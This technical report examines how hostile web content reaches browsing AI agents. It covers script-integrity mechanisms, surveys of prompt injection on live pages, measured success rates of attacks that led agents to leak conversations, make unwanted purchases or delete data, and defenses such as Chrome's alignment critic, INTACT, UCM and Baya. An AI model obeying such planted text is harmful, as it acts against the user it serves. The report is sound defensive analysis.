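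The major browsers now support the Integrity-Policy header for scripts. web.dev's *New to the web platform in November* lists support from version 138 of Chrome and Edge and version 145 of Firefox, but none in Safari. The Safari entry appears to be wrong or outdated, since *Integrity-Policy*, documentation from the security vendor CentralCSP, reports that Chrome, Firefox and Safari all enforce the policy. Kilic (2025), announcing the plan for Firefox in *Intent to prototype and ship*, calls the header "a first milestone" toward checking whole web applications. Helme's June 2026 crawl counts many security headers but gives no figure for this one.

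Under W3C's draft, the header requires a hash but doesn't restrict who supplies it. If a supplier's approved script adds a second script and attaches a hash for it, the browser accepts the second script even though the site's operator never saw it. The rule does block a level 2 script that has no hash. On a site that depends on advertising, this would probably block much of the advertising too, which is a strong reason for the operator not to use the header.

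The second feature, signature-based integrity, is meant for files that change. The supplier creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The site's operator puts the public key in the script tag where the hash would go. The supplier signs each version it releases with the private key. The browser runs the file only if the signature matches the public key and the file matches the signed hash that the supplier's server sends with it.

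WICG's draft specification *Signature-based Integrity* emphasizes that a signature proves who approved a file but nothing about what is in it. An operator who uses a hash can inspect one version and allow only that, while one who uses a signature agrees in advance to whatever the supplier signs. A stolen key is also hard to replace, because every site that uses it has to edit its pages.

Fewer browsers support signature-based integrity than Integrity-Policy. Web Platform DX's *Signature-based resource integrity* lists it in Chrome and Edge since version 141, released in autumn 2025, but not in Firefox or Safari. Before that release, Chromium's developers noted in their *Intent to Ship* (2025) that WebKit, Safari's engine, supported the idea and that Mozilla had taken no position. The draft comes from a group that develops early proposals, and it is not on the W3C's standards track.

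### The payment-card rules

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is the card companies' set of security rules for businesses that handle card payments. Two of its requirements, mandatory since 31 March 2025, concern the scripts on payment pages. Under Requirement 6.4.3, a business must keep an inventory of these scripts with a reason for each, confirm that each is authorized and ensure its integrity. Requirement 11.6.1 calls for a system that alerts staff to unauthorized changes in the page's scripts and security headers, as received by the customer's browser. The system must check at least weekly, unless the business's own risk analysis justifies a different interval. The standard doesn't prescribe one technology, but Helme notes that it recommends SRI as one strategy.

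The first requirement addresses the mistake for which the UK regulator fined Ticketmaster, and the second would probably have shortened that four-month breach. Weekly checks are much less useful against short attacks. A check at a random time each week has about a one in ten chance of happening during a 17-hour compromise like Optimizely's.

An agent that enters a card number may benefit from these rules, but they don't cover the product pages, forums and news sites where it does most of its reading.

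### What the tools would have done in three known attacks

We can infer how each tool would probably have performed from how it works and from published accounts of the attacks. Attackers bought polyfill.io in one case, stole the key to Awesome Motive's delivery network in another, and exploited a flaw in Optimizely's product in a third.

| Tool | polyfill.io | Awesome Motive | Optimizely |
|---|---|---|---|
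| SRI | Hardly usable, because the script varied by browser | Blocks the altered file if the site had a hash for it | The same, but may also block the customer's own changes |
| CSP list of hosts | Allows the altered file | Allows the altered file | Allows the altered file |
| Signature | Allows it if the buyer also got the private key | Blocks it if the attacker couldn't reach the private key | Probably allows it if the product signs its scripts automatically |
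| LiMS | Blocks it only if the server gets the hostile version | The same | The same |

Polyfill.io is a poor argument for SRI, although people often cite it as one. The service sent each browser only the features that browser lacked, so an operator who added one hash would have blocked the script for many legitimate visitors. The operator could have copied a fixed version to the site's own server or removed the script.

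A CSP would have allowed the script because its address hadn't changed. If the altered script had then tried to load more code from an unlisted domain, a strict list of allowed domains could have blocked that, but "strict-dynamic" would have allowed it if the altered script had a nonce. A LiMS rule against newly registered domains wouldn't have helped, because polyfill.io was an old domain. In their introduction, So and colleagues mention the attack, but they leave it out when they match their rules to past incidents.

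Integrity-Policy would have protected visitors in a cruder way. The polyfill.io script had no hash, so on a site that enforced the header, the browser would have blocked it before the sale as well as after. The site could not have used the script at all.

### What an agent still reads unchecked

Hashes and loading policies protect against altered code, but an agent is also at risk from the text it reads. A hash verifies the contents of one file but not the material that the file fetches when it runs. For example, a review widget may pass its hash check on every visit and then download the latest reviews from its supplier, so the model reads text that nobody has verified.

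| What the agent may read | What SRI checks | What a CSP checks |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the site's own document | Nothing | Nothing |
| Text written into a supplier's script | The whole file, if its tag has a hash | The file's address |
| Text that a script downloads later | Nothing | The address it comes from |
| Text in a frame | Nothing | The address of the frame |
| Text in an advertisement | Nothing, unless it is part of a hashed script | At most, the address that serves it |
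| A user's review or comment | Nothing | Whether code hidden in it may run |

SRI currently applies only to scripts and to linked files such as style sheets. According to W3C's draft, a later version will probably cover frames, images and video. That would help with frames whose contents never change, but not with advertising frames, which are meant to show different content to different visitors. An operator also couldn't hash a discussion page in advance, because its users haven't written the comments yet.

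Someone who runs an agent can't add these protections to other people's sites, so any further restrictions have to go into the agent's own browser or harness. An agent in an ordinary browser gets the site's protections, since the browser performs the checks before any script runs. An agent that fetches pages without running their scripts avoids executing hostile code, but it still reads whatever the site's document contains.

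The operator of an agent with a short list of approved sites could keep hashes of those sites' scripts and raise an alarm when one changes. Most regularly observed scripts change within eight days, so this would raise far too many alarms to investigate. It makes more sense to monitor the few scripts that have been stable for months, or the set of domains that a payment page contacts.

For each approved site, a reviewer can record which suppliers' scripts all have hashes, whether the site or the supplier provides those hashes, and whether a policy restricts scripts to named hosts. This record can justify lowering the estimated risk from a particular supplier's code, but not from advertisers, sellers or users, because their words reach the model in the same way whether or not the site uses hashes or loading policies.

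## Judging how often hostile text reaches an agent and changes what it does

The chance that hostile text changes what an agent does on a given visit is the chance that the page has such text where the agent will read it, multiplied by the chance that the agent then obeys it. Surveys of live pages help estimate the first, and tests of models and agents help estimate the second.

### How many live pages carry instructions for AI

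Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They took the phrases mostly from earlier research and industry reports. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They also searched with Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet and can find pages that no other site links to.

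The searches produced 31,206 matches, many of them in tutorials and articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers grouped similar matches, often labeling a whole group at once, and kept those that worked as an instruction to an AI system. They confirmed 15,387. Their rule was to count every match in an HTTP header as genuine, since such phrases hardly ever get there by accident. Headers account for 7,887 of the confirmed cases, just over half.

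Only the Common Crawl part can show how common these instructions are, because the other two services returned only matching pages. It has 12,075 confirmed cases on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

The true figures are higher, because the search would miss unfamiliar wording, most other languages and text inside images. But many of the cases it did find were in headers, which would never reach an agent that works in a browser, because they aren't in the screenshot, accessibility tree or page HTML that its model gets. Without the headers, the Common Crawl part has about 6,700 cases.

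The instructions are very repetitive. When the researchers grouped cases with nearly the same wording, 54 templates covered 95% of the cases, and the most common template accounted for 3,504. Filtering would be easy if attackers kept using these templates. But some of the repetition comes from the method, because a search for known phrases finds text that resembles known attacks.

These instructions were least common on the 10,000 most popular sites and most common on sites ranked between 100,000 and one million, although job boards and shops had higher rates even near the top of the ranking. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an instruction then.

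### Who places them, and why

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the Common Crawl cases by who had put them on the page.

| Writer | Cases | Share of cases | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site operator | 9,731 | 80.6% | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributor, such as a job poster or seller | 2,124 | 17.6% | 2,058 | 25 |
| User, mostly in comments | 220 | 1.8% | 127 | 81 |

Users account for a small share of the cases, but they were responsible for the instructions on 81 of the 285 hosts, or 28%. The shares differ because an operator who adds one line to the server's settings puts it on every page of the site, whereas a commenter usually reaches one page at a time. The count of hosts is more useful to a reviewer with a list of approved sites.

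Many of the instructions were defensive. Across all three sources, 4,093 cases were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 were meant to make automated visitors reveal themselves, for example when they fill in a sign-up form. A case could have more than one aim.

The largest group, 8,894 cases, was meant to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce useless output. The researchers class this as offensive, but much of it appears to have been defensive too. Disruptive instructions appeared on 1,864 hosts and protective ones on 1,795. There were only 2,042 hosts in total, so at least 1,617 had both, and their operators were probably trying to keep scrapers away. An agent working for an ordinary user can still encounter these defenses. If it obeys one, the user may get a nonsensical summary even though the site's operator wasn't targeting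 them.

Instructions meant to exploit an agent were much rarer. In 1,521 cases, on 139 hosts, the instructions were meant to promote a product, a source or a job candidate, or to secure a good review. Only 13 cases, on ten hosts, were attempts to extract secrets.

### What the survey could not have found

None of the three kinds of writer in the survey is an advertiser or a supplier of scripts, but these parties may have placed instructions that the survey missed. The researchers searched Common Crawl, which stores what a site's server sends. Text that a supplier's script adds later, in the visitor's browser, isn't in the archive. The researchers opened some of the pages in a real browser, but only to check whether instructions already found were visible to people.

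The survey therefore provides no evidence about text from deeper in the inclusion chain. That is a large gap, since Iqbal's tracing attributed more than a fifth of the elements on an average page to third parties, and scripts had created many of those elements. The archive also lacks pages behind a login and content that sites show only to particular AI agents.

In April 2026, Google published its own search of Common Crawl, leaving social media for a later study. Most of its early matches were also educational material. According to SecurityWeek, the genuine cases included pranks, attempts to deter agents, search engine optimization and helpful guidance, along with some malicious attacks. Khodayari and colleagues cite Google's finding that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but they note that Google published no estimate of how common injections are. The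 rise is hard to interpret because the starting number is unknown and probably small. According to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google also saw no significant number of the advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025.

### Attacks reported on live sites in 2026

Security companies have described individual attacks in more detail. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, covers attacks found in the company's monitoring data. One site posed as a well-known betting company and tried to get AI systems to recommend it. Another tried to have an agent delete a database. A third tried to sign the user up for a paid plan through an instruction in a separate script file. The site hosted that file itself, so no supplier was involved, but a search of stored pages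 would probably have missed the instruction.

In April, the security company Forcepoint reported ten more live injections, some of them meant to commit financial fraud, destroy data or steal access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Zscaler's ThreatLabz documented two campaigns, one a payment scam posing as software documentation and the other an imitation of a cryptocurrency service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the attackers first pushed their sites up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find them. An agent that searches the open web may therefore meet hostile pages far more often than their share of all pages suggests.

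In the advertising case that Unit 42 found in December 2025, a page selling glasses with a fake discount contained 24 injections, all meant to persuade an AI ad checker to approve the page. Unit 42 calls it the first such case it has observed and knows of no confirmed success against a working ad checker. The case shows that a scammer who buys advertising has thought about AI readers. If the checker had been fooled, the advertiser would have gained a place on other companies' pages. But the injections were on the advertiser's own page, so the case doesn't show hostile text reaching a shopper's agent through an ad on someone else's site.

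Unit 42 attributes its cases to malicious websites, and the attackers Zscaler describes also ran their own sites. The writers of the hostile text were therefore first parties in the inclusion chain. Attackers have compromised suppliers in other cases, but these reports don't describe anyone doing so to plant instructions for agents.

No report of a live injection shows how often agents obeyed it. In a test, Brave's researchers asked Mozilla's Tabstack, a service that browses for AI agents, to summarize a page they had set up. Tabstack instead sent the conversation to a server the researchers controlled, without asking for confirmation. Brave reported the fault on 13 May 2026, and Mozilla confirmed a fix on 1 June. The test shows that an attack could succeed completely against a commercial product, but not how often one would.

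### How often models obeyed instructions from live pages

Khodayari and colleagues also tested the instructions they had found. They picked 100 different ones at random and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them. Each model received each page once in each of four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers read every answer and counted a success when the model followed the instruction instead of summarizing.

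| Form of the page | Model obeyed | Trial failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all tags removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure, made for AI | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Whole server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models obeyed most often, in 8.0% of trials with plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups of models. The researchers think tags help because most of these instructions are hidden from human visitors, and the markup that hides them is also a sign to the model that something is odd. Plain text doesn't show whether a person could have seen the instructions.

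Most of the errors occurred because the page was too long for the model, and failed trials count as trials where the model didn't obey. Leaving them out raises the rate for HTML only to about 1.4%, so they don't explain the difference between the forms. The plain-text rate may also be too low, because instructions in headers appear only in the whole server response, and any in the sample never reached the models that received plain text.

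Closed commercial models pointed out the injection in about a quarter of their trials, and small models did so in about 5%. In six trials, a model warned about the injected instruction and followed it anyway.

Overall, the models obeyed in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. With one page in 124,000 affected, that works out to roughly one obeyed instruction per eight million page visits. An agent that opened 1,000 random pages a day would reach an affected page about every four months and obey an instruction on one about every 22 years.

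This shows that the background level of injections on the web is too low to matter much, but it doesn't estimate any agent's risk, because agents don't visit pages at random. Nearly all of the risk comes from attackers who write text for particular agents and put it where those agents will read it. The instructions in the survey were mostly fixed, generic text aimed at scrapers, so they are a poor guide to how well a tailored attack would work.

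### How often agents acted on planted text

In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a working imitation of an online shop to test agents that could take actions such as buying, rather than only write summaries. Their benchmark, StakeBench, gives the attacker only what ordinary users and sellers control, namely reviews, ratings and product details. In 156 of its 264 cases, the hostile text is in the shop's content. The rest alter the user's own request, so they aren't evidence of what an agent inherits from a page.

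The researchers tested two agents, Browser Use and the browser extension NanoBrowser, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran every case three times. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as making an unwanted purchase or canceling an order. Another model judged the results and agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time. Attacks through the shop's content succeeded in 41.7% to 68.6% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Changing the model changed the success rate by 27 percentage points for NanoBrowser but by less than one for Browser Use, so a rate measured with one agent doesn't necessarily apply to another that uses the same model.

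These rates are high partly because of the study's design. The models date from 2025, and the researchers added no defenses. They chose their attack templates after pilot runs on other models, which may have favored attacks that work. In one kind of purchase attack, the researchers also varied how closely the attacker's aim matched the user's task, and success depended heavily on the match. The attack succeeded in 71% of runs with Browser Use and 79% with NanoBrowser when it promoted the kind of product the user wanted, but in 31% and 28% when it promoted a different kind.

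On the other hand, an agent that gets lost before it reaches the hostile text counts as having resisted it. When the researchers started Browser Use directly at the text, the attack success rate in one set of purchase cases rose from 71% to 97%. As agents get better at finishing long tasks, they will reach more hostile text, so the measured attack success rate could rise even if they were no easier to persuade.

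Attacks aimed at the user succeeded in about half of runs but disrupted the user's task in fewer than one in five, so users would often have noticed nothing. Checking whether the agent finished its task is therefore a poor way to detect an attack.

Hostile text can also change an agent's answer without giving it instructions. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, asked 13 models for recommendations on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced some of the search results with their own pages. They counted an attack as successful if the answer recommended the attacker's product. The success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Hidden instructions succeeded in only 0.3% of cases on average. False evidence worked much better, and the most elaborate kind, in which invented sources cited one another, succeeded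 in 37.2% of cases on average.

Training a model to ignore commands on web pages may therefore leave it open to ordinary deception. A fake review that praises a product contains no command, and an agent that shops for someone is supposed to consider reviews. The test assumed that the attacker's pages had already reached the top of the search results, which is often the hardest part of a real attack.

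### What developers publish about their newest models

Developers' own tests show rapid improvement. Anthropic tests browser agents with an adaptive attacker, a program that gets 100 attempts in each environment and adjusts to the results. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards around the model, 7.6% with the company's earlier safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Most of the protection in that test came from the software around the model, so the 1.4% rate doesn't apply to an agent that uses the same model without those safeguards.

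Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, the model's system card (the safety report published with it) lists no successful prompt injection attacks across 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the previous version, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the new model's safety as an agent improved most on prompt injection, including in browser use.

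A model can resist attacks in all 129 scenarios and still be vulnerable. If each scenario were one independent attack, a model with a true attack success rate of 2.3% would resist all 129 about one time in twenty. Zero successes would be stronger evidence if each scenario included several attempts. Either way, the scenarios include only attacks the testers thought of.

These figures also go out of date within months. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's September 2026 system card, reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection improved again in those models. The Fable 5.2 card followed in November and, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), has a section on prompt injection in agentic systems. A reviewer should use the figure for the exact model the agent runs, along with the test conditions.

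### Why the rates can't be compared directly

The published percentages count different things.

| Test | Model | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues, plain text | 13 models | Summaries in which the model obeyed, one attempt each | 3.9% |
| StakeBench | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's aim, with no added defenses | 41.7% to 68.6% |
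| Recommendations from altered search results | 13 models | Answers that recommended the attacker's product | 0.0% to 31.4% |
| Anthropic's browser test | Claude Opus 4.5 | Attacks that worked, out of all those the model encountered | 8.0% without safeguards, 1.4% with improved ones |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 | Attacks that had worked by the 200th attempt | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
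| Gray Swan | Claude Opus 5 | Attacks that had worked after 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The number of attempts makes the most difference to whether an attack succeeds. VentureBeat gives figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, but the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. A buyer who saw only one of these three results would badly misjudge the model.

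No simple formula converts the success rate for a single attempt into the rate for repeated attempts. If the attempts were independent, like the suppliers in the earlier calculation, a 17.8% chance on each would give 95% after 15 attempts and almost 100% after 200. The measured 78.6% is well below that, probably because some situations are easy to exploit while almost every attack fails in others. An average doesn't show this difference, and an attacker would look for the situations that are easy to exploit.

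Anthropic's browser figure for Opus 4.5 also comes from many attempts, but it is the percentage of individual attacks that succeeded. Suppose a test has ten environments with 100 attacks in each, and 14 of the 1,000 attacks succeed. The rate is 1.4% whether all 14 successes were in one environment or the attacker got through at least once in all ten. The Gray Swan result measures what the attacker had achieved after 15 tries, so 1.4% and 2.0% aren't meaningfully close.

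Whether to use the single-attempt or the repeated-attempt rate depends on the attacker. Someone who posts a single comment without knowing which agents will read it gets roughly one attempt. But an attacker who targets a particular product can often obtain a copy, practice on it in private, and post only the comment that works. The repeated-attempt rate would then be the better guide, even though the site's operator would see only one comment.

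Simulated pages also differ in that the tester puts the hostile text where the agent is almost certain to read it. The results therefore estimate how often an agent obeys an attack it has encountered, not how often it encounters one. A test that tells the model to obey the hostile text, as Iqbal's test of INTACT did, measures only what the surrounding controls can stop.

### Getting a figure for a particular agent

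An operator can directly measure how often hostile text affects an agent by testing it with the same model, harness, page format and safeguards it uses in deployment. The test pages should put hostile text in the places the inventory assigns to outsiders, such as reviews and advertising spaces. Some of that text should offer false evidence instead of instructions. The operator should record what the agent does as well as what it says, and separately count the runs in which it never reached the text.

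Showing that attacks rarely succeed takes many runs. If no attack succeeds in *n* independent runs, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 runs without a success. Even at a 1% rate, an agent that met a different hostile page every week would have about a 41% chance of at least one attack succeeding within a year, assuming the pages' chances of success were independent.

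## Limiting what an untrusted party can make the agent do

An agent that reads enough hostile text will probably obey some of it, so whoever builds or configures the agent has to decide how much damage one successful attack could do. Some controls reduce what the agent can reach. Others keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions, or make the agent stop and ask for approval. All of these controls still require trusting someone, and each one takes time, costs money or makes the agent less useful.

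### Running the agent with less access

The simplest control is to run the agent in a browser where the user isn't logged in to anything. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, from the security company Trail of Bits, reports tests of several agentic browsers in which hostile text made the agent leak data from sites where the user was logged in. The attacks worked because the agents' requests automatically carried the user's cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in. Trail of Bits doesn't name the browsers because their makers declined coordinated disclosure.

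A quick way to limit what hostile text can make an agent do is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser that has no access to the user's cookies, history or stored data. This works even when no one knows who wrote which parts of a page, because the agent can't open the user's mailbox even if it follows hostile instructions. But the agent also can't check an order or change a booking. The user can log in to a site inside the separate browser for a particular task, which brings back the risk for that site only.

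Trail of Bits also suggests replacing general browsing tools with a narrower tool for each service, such as one for Gmail. A misled agent could then do less, but someone would have to build dozens of tools, and the agent would be of little use on an unfamiliar site.

### Extending the same-origin policy to agents

For the longer term, Trail of Bits proposes a version of the same-origin policy for agents. The browser would list every origin whose content had entered the conversation, treating each file as a separate origin. The list would determine what the agent could request.

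| Origins in the conversation | Requests the agent may make |
|---|---|
| None | Any |
| One | Only to that origin |
| More than one | None, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model |

Web search returns text from many sites at once, so the agent could use it only while the list was empty.

Suppose a review on a shop's page tells the agent to look in the user's mailbox. The shop is the only origin on the list, so the browser refuses the request to the mailbox even if the review persuaded the agent. The browser can enforce this rule without labels on the page or a model's judgment. The rule would also restrict what a supplier's script could make the agent do by writing text into the shop's document, because that text would count as the shop's and could lead the agent only to the shop.

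However, the rule would make the agent much less useful. An agent that had read one shop's prices couldn't open a second shop to compare them. The rule also doesn't limit what happens within a site, so the same review could still get the agent to change the user's delivery address at that shop. Trail of Bits says the proposal needs more research.

### Chrome's lists of origins and its second model

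Google's agent in Chrome works under a looser rule that allows several origins at once. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, justifies this with the example of an agent that collects ingredients from a recipe site and fills a shopping cart on a different site.

1. The planning model proposes the sites it needs, and a separate gating function decides which of them are relevant to the user's task. The gating function never receives web content, so text on a page can't influence it directly.
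2. Each relevant origin goes on one of two lists. The agent may read content from a read-only origin, and may also click and type on a read-writable one. If a frame's origin isn't on the lists, Chrome leaves the frame out of the model's view.
3. When the planning model proposes an action, a second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page content, and it can veto the action. After repeated vetoes, the agent can return control to the user.
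4. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. The agent also tries to pause before a purchase, a message or another consequential action.

Chrome also uses a classifier to scan every page for prompt injection while the agent works. When the model generates a web address, Chrome allows it only if it is a known public one, because a made-up address can carry private data to an attacker's server.

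The lists limit leaks because a misled agent can send what it has read only to writable origins. The critic should catch actions unrelated to the task, such as messaging a stranger while searching for shoes. It is less likely to catch the agent buying the wrong shoes, because that looks much like buying the right ones.

According to Parker, Google's initial version of this design kept only the read-writable list, and Google planned to adjust the system after seeing how the limits affected people's tasks. On 16 January, Bawa wrote in *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (2026) that the team was still planning to roll out the protections. The agent, called auto browse, launched on 28 January, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). By April, the team was tuning the protections based on real use and had built more sets of test attacks,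 Bawa reports in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (2026).

*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) is the newest account and describes the same critic and the same limit to relevant origins. It adds that Chrome now tags pages in the user's browsing history if an agent opened them in the background, and that companies can apply their rules against data leaks to agents as well as employees. Berschadski is firmer than Parker about confirmations, writing that Chrome requires human approval before any high-stakes action. It's unclear from the post whether Chrome now keeps the separate read-only list, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that it does.

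Parker says Google measures the success rate of simulated attacks after each engineering change but gives no figures, so the public evidence for Chrome's design is a description of how it should work.

Iqbal identifies a gap in the design itself. Chrome uses origin to decide what to hide from the model, so it doesn't hide what a third party's script has written into the main document, such as the advertiser's "Buy Now" button. The model receives that content as if it were the site's own. The critic and the confirmations still apply to whatever the agent then tries to do.

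### Deciding on one element at a time

Iqbal's prototype, INTACT, closes that gap by tracing which script wrote each element. It also shows the model one element at a time and lets it decide only what to do with that element. A conventional planner gives the model the whole page, so a sentence in one place can lead to a click in another.

Suppose a user asks the agent to search the retailer Sam's Club for paper towels.

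1. INTACT cuts the page into chunks of about 1,500 characters. The model checks each chunk for anything the task needs, and INTACT goes through the most suitable one element by element.
2. At the search box, the model receives the user's request and the markup of the box, and decides to type "paper towels".
3. At the next button, the model receives the request, the button's markup and a short log. The log records that the agent typed into a field two elements back in the same form, but includes no text from the page. The model decides to click.
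4. The harness checks that each element allows the chosen action. It would reject a click on an ordinary heading, for example, whatever the heading said.
5. The harness asks the user before it acts on any third-party element.

INTACT trusts the user, the browser, the harness and the site's own server and scripts. It doesn't trust the model, which Iqbal assumes an attacker can persuade of anything. Customers' reviews count as the site's own content, so the harness would follow a link inside one without asking, but a review still can't cause a click elsewhere on the page.

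Iqbal tested the design on copies of 1,091 live pages, each with one added attack. Half the attacks asked the agent to click something else on the page, and half asked it to copy text from the page into the attacker's field. Iqbal instructed the model to obey injected instructions even when they conflicted with the user's task.

The conventional planner followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks produced a step in the plan, and each of those steps could at most have led to a request for the user's consent. Neither figure measures how often attacks would succeed in real use, because a model that was trying to resist would follow fewer attacks, and the 12.8% doesn't count completed attacks.

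INTACT's planner let through only eight of the 545 attacks that pointed to another element, but 132 of the 546 that contained a request for data. In all eight, the model tried to click the attacker's note, which wasn't clickable. In most of the 132, it proposed clicking the attacker's "Continue" button, which looked like the next step of a form. INTACT never copied the requested data, because the model couldn't see it while deciding about the attacker's field.

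This protection makes planning much slower. The median plan took 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 for the conventional planner, because INTACT called the model 55 times instead of once. Iqbal estimates that running many of the calls in parallel would reduce the wait to 12.5 seconds, but hasn't built that version. The cost per plan roughly doubled, to less than half a cent.

Another drawback is the quality of the plans. A model acting as judge rated 10% of INTACT's plans unsuitable for the task, against 4.9% of the conventional planner's, and reached no verdict on about a third of each planner's plans. By its ratings, INTACT's restrictions spoiled an otherwise suitable plan on only 3.7% of tasks. However, the same model wrote and judged the plans, and none of the plans were carried out. INTACT also can't compare values in separate elements, so it is poorly suited to finding the cheapest of several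 products.

### Hiding or restricting strangers' text

Two other defenses try to separate strangers' text from the site's own before the model plans anything. One, Untrusted Content Masking (UCM) by Nikolić and colleagues, replaces each untrusted region with a placeholder, such as "review 3". To get information about a region, the agent queries a second model, which reads the text but can't act. The answer must be a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. The agent can therefore receive a review's four-star rating, but not a sentence telling it to visit another site.

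UCM depends on the site's owner being honest and the labels being correct. The researchers tested it with a strengthened version of WASP, a published set of attacks on web agents, because the original attacks no longer worked on recent models. The attacks succeeded in 17% of cases against an undefended agent, in 8% when the agent's instructions included a warning, and in none with UCM. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the one region containing the attack, the rate with UCM rose to 6%. These rates have wide margins of error, but a single wrong label clearly removes the guarantee.

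On ten imitation websites, the agent completed as many tasks with UCM as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, it failed at a few tasks that needed free text, such as a contributor's name. It completed those tasks when the researchers let the second model return user-approved text.

A false answer of the right type can still do harm. If the second model checks for the agent whether a hidden name belongs to the right project, and an attacker gets that model to answer yes, the agent may change the wrong project. Nikolić and colleagues suggest checking all the candidates and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering.

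Prismata, by Villa and colleagues, restricts what an agent can see and do on a web page without needing labels from the site. A model decides whether each button, link and field is in scope for the user's task, based on the elements that enclose it and without seeing the rest of the page. If the user wants to buy a bow tie, the model should decide that the password settings are out of scope. Another process works inward from the outermost elements to identify who wrote each region. It usually reaches a heading such as "Reviews" before the reviews themselves, so it can restrict the whole region without reading them. Ordinary code then removes some regions and makes others read-only, and it rejects any action on a restricted element.

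This depends on the page having such clues. Villa and colleagues found that in about one in a thousand cases, strangers' text enclosed a control with no clue before it, and most of those controls were ordinary links. When they tested the defense against deceptive pop-ups, the rate at which the agent clicked on them fell from 85.5% to 0.7%.

On pages without attacks, the share of tasks the agent completed fell by about a ninth, from 29.9% to 26.6%. Model calls cost about 50% more and took about 2.5 times as long in total. Some calls ran at the same time, so the user's wait may have grown by less.

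Iqbal objects that both defenses treat text written by a third party's script as the site's own unless a label or clue shows otherwise. Iqbal also objects that when a model chooses the labels, they depend on the kind of judgment that attackers exploit.

### Writing the program before seeing the page

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having the agent plan the whole task before it sees any live content. The agent, Baya, turns the user's request into a short Python program that can use only a fixed set of operations for that site, such as searching for products or adding one to the cart. Baya tests the program on made-up data, and a separate system then runs it on the real site.

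Text from the site can fill in the program's variables or select one of its existing branches, but it can't add an operation. If the program fails, Baya may rewrite it up to three times, using error messages that contain no website content. Some programs also call a model to interpret text, for example to judge whether a reviewer was complaining about size. That model can only return a value, and it was needed in 11 of 627 runs.

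Baya requires trust in the site's operator and the people who built the set of operations. The researchers built these sets by hand, and a site's existing programming interface often wasn't enough. The interface of their test forum had only 16 operations, which covered a third of the tasks, so they wrote browser scripts for the rest. Someone also has to update the set when the site changes.

Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks across four imitation sites, in tests with three models. An ordinary agent with the same operations completed 66.7%, and one that used only the browser completed 55.1%. Baya took 327 seconds and cost $0.70 per task, compared with 87 seconds and $0.34 for the ordinary agent with the same operations. Baya did worse where the site's pages offered a shortcut. For example, reordering an item takes one click in the shop's order history but a long series of operations in a program.

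In 84 WASP attacks with each model, Baya never took a step toward the attacker's aim. The ordinary agent with the same operations took such a step in 16.2% of attacks, and the browser-only agent did so in 25.5%, but in almost every setting neither completed a single attack. The test is therefore weak evidence that Baya prevents harm. The stronger evidence is that its planner never reads the attacker's text.

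This design can't handle a request such as "read my boss's email and do what it says", because the steps are in the email. A seller's false description can also still get the program to buy a counterfeit. Chow and colleagues consider ordinary agents better for sites that change often, for open-ended exploration and for tasks that span many sites.

### What asking the user can and can't do

Chrome, INTACT and UCM all leave some decisions to the user. This makes sense because the user knows what they wanted, and no label or list of origins records that. A confirmation just before a payment also works no matter who wrote the text that misled the agent, as long as the user checks the cart.

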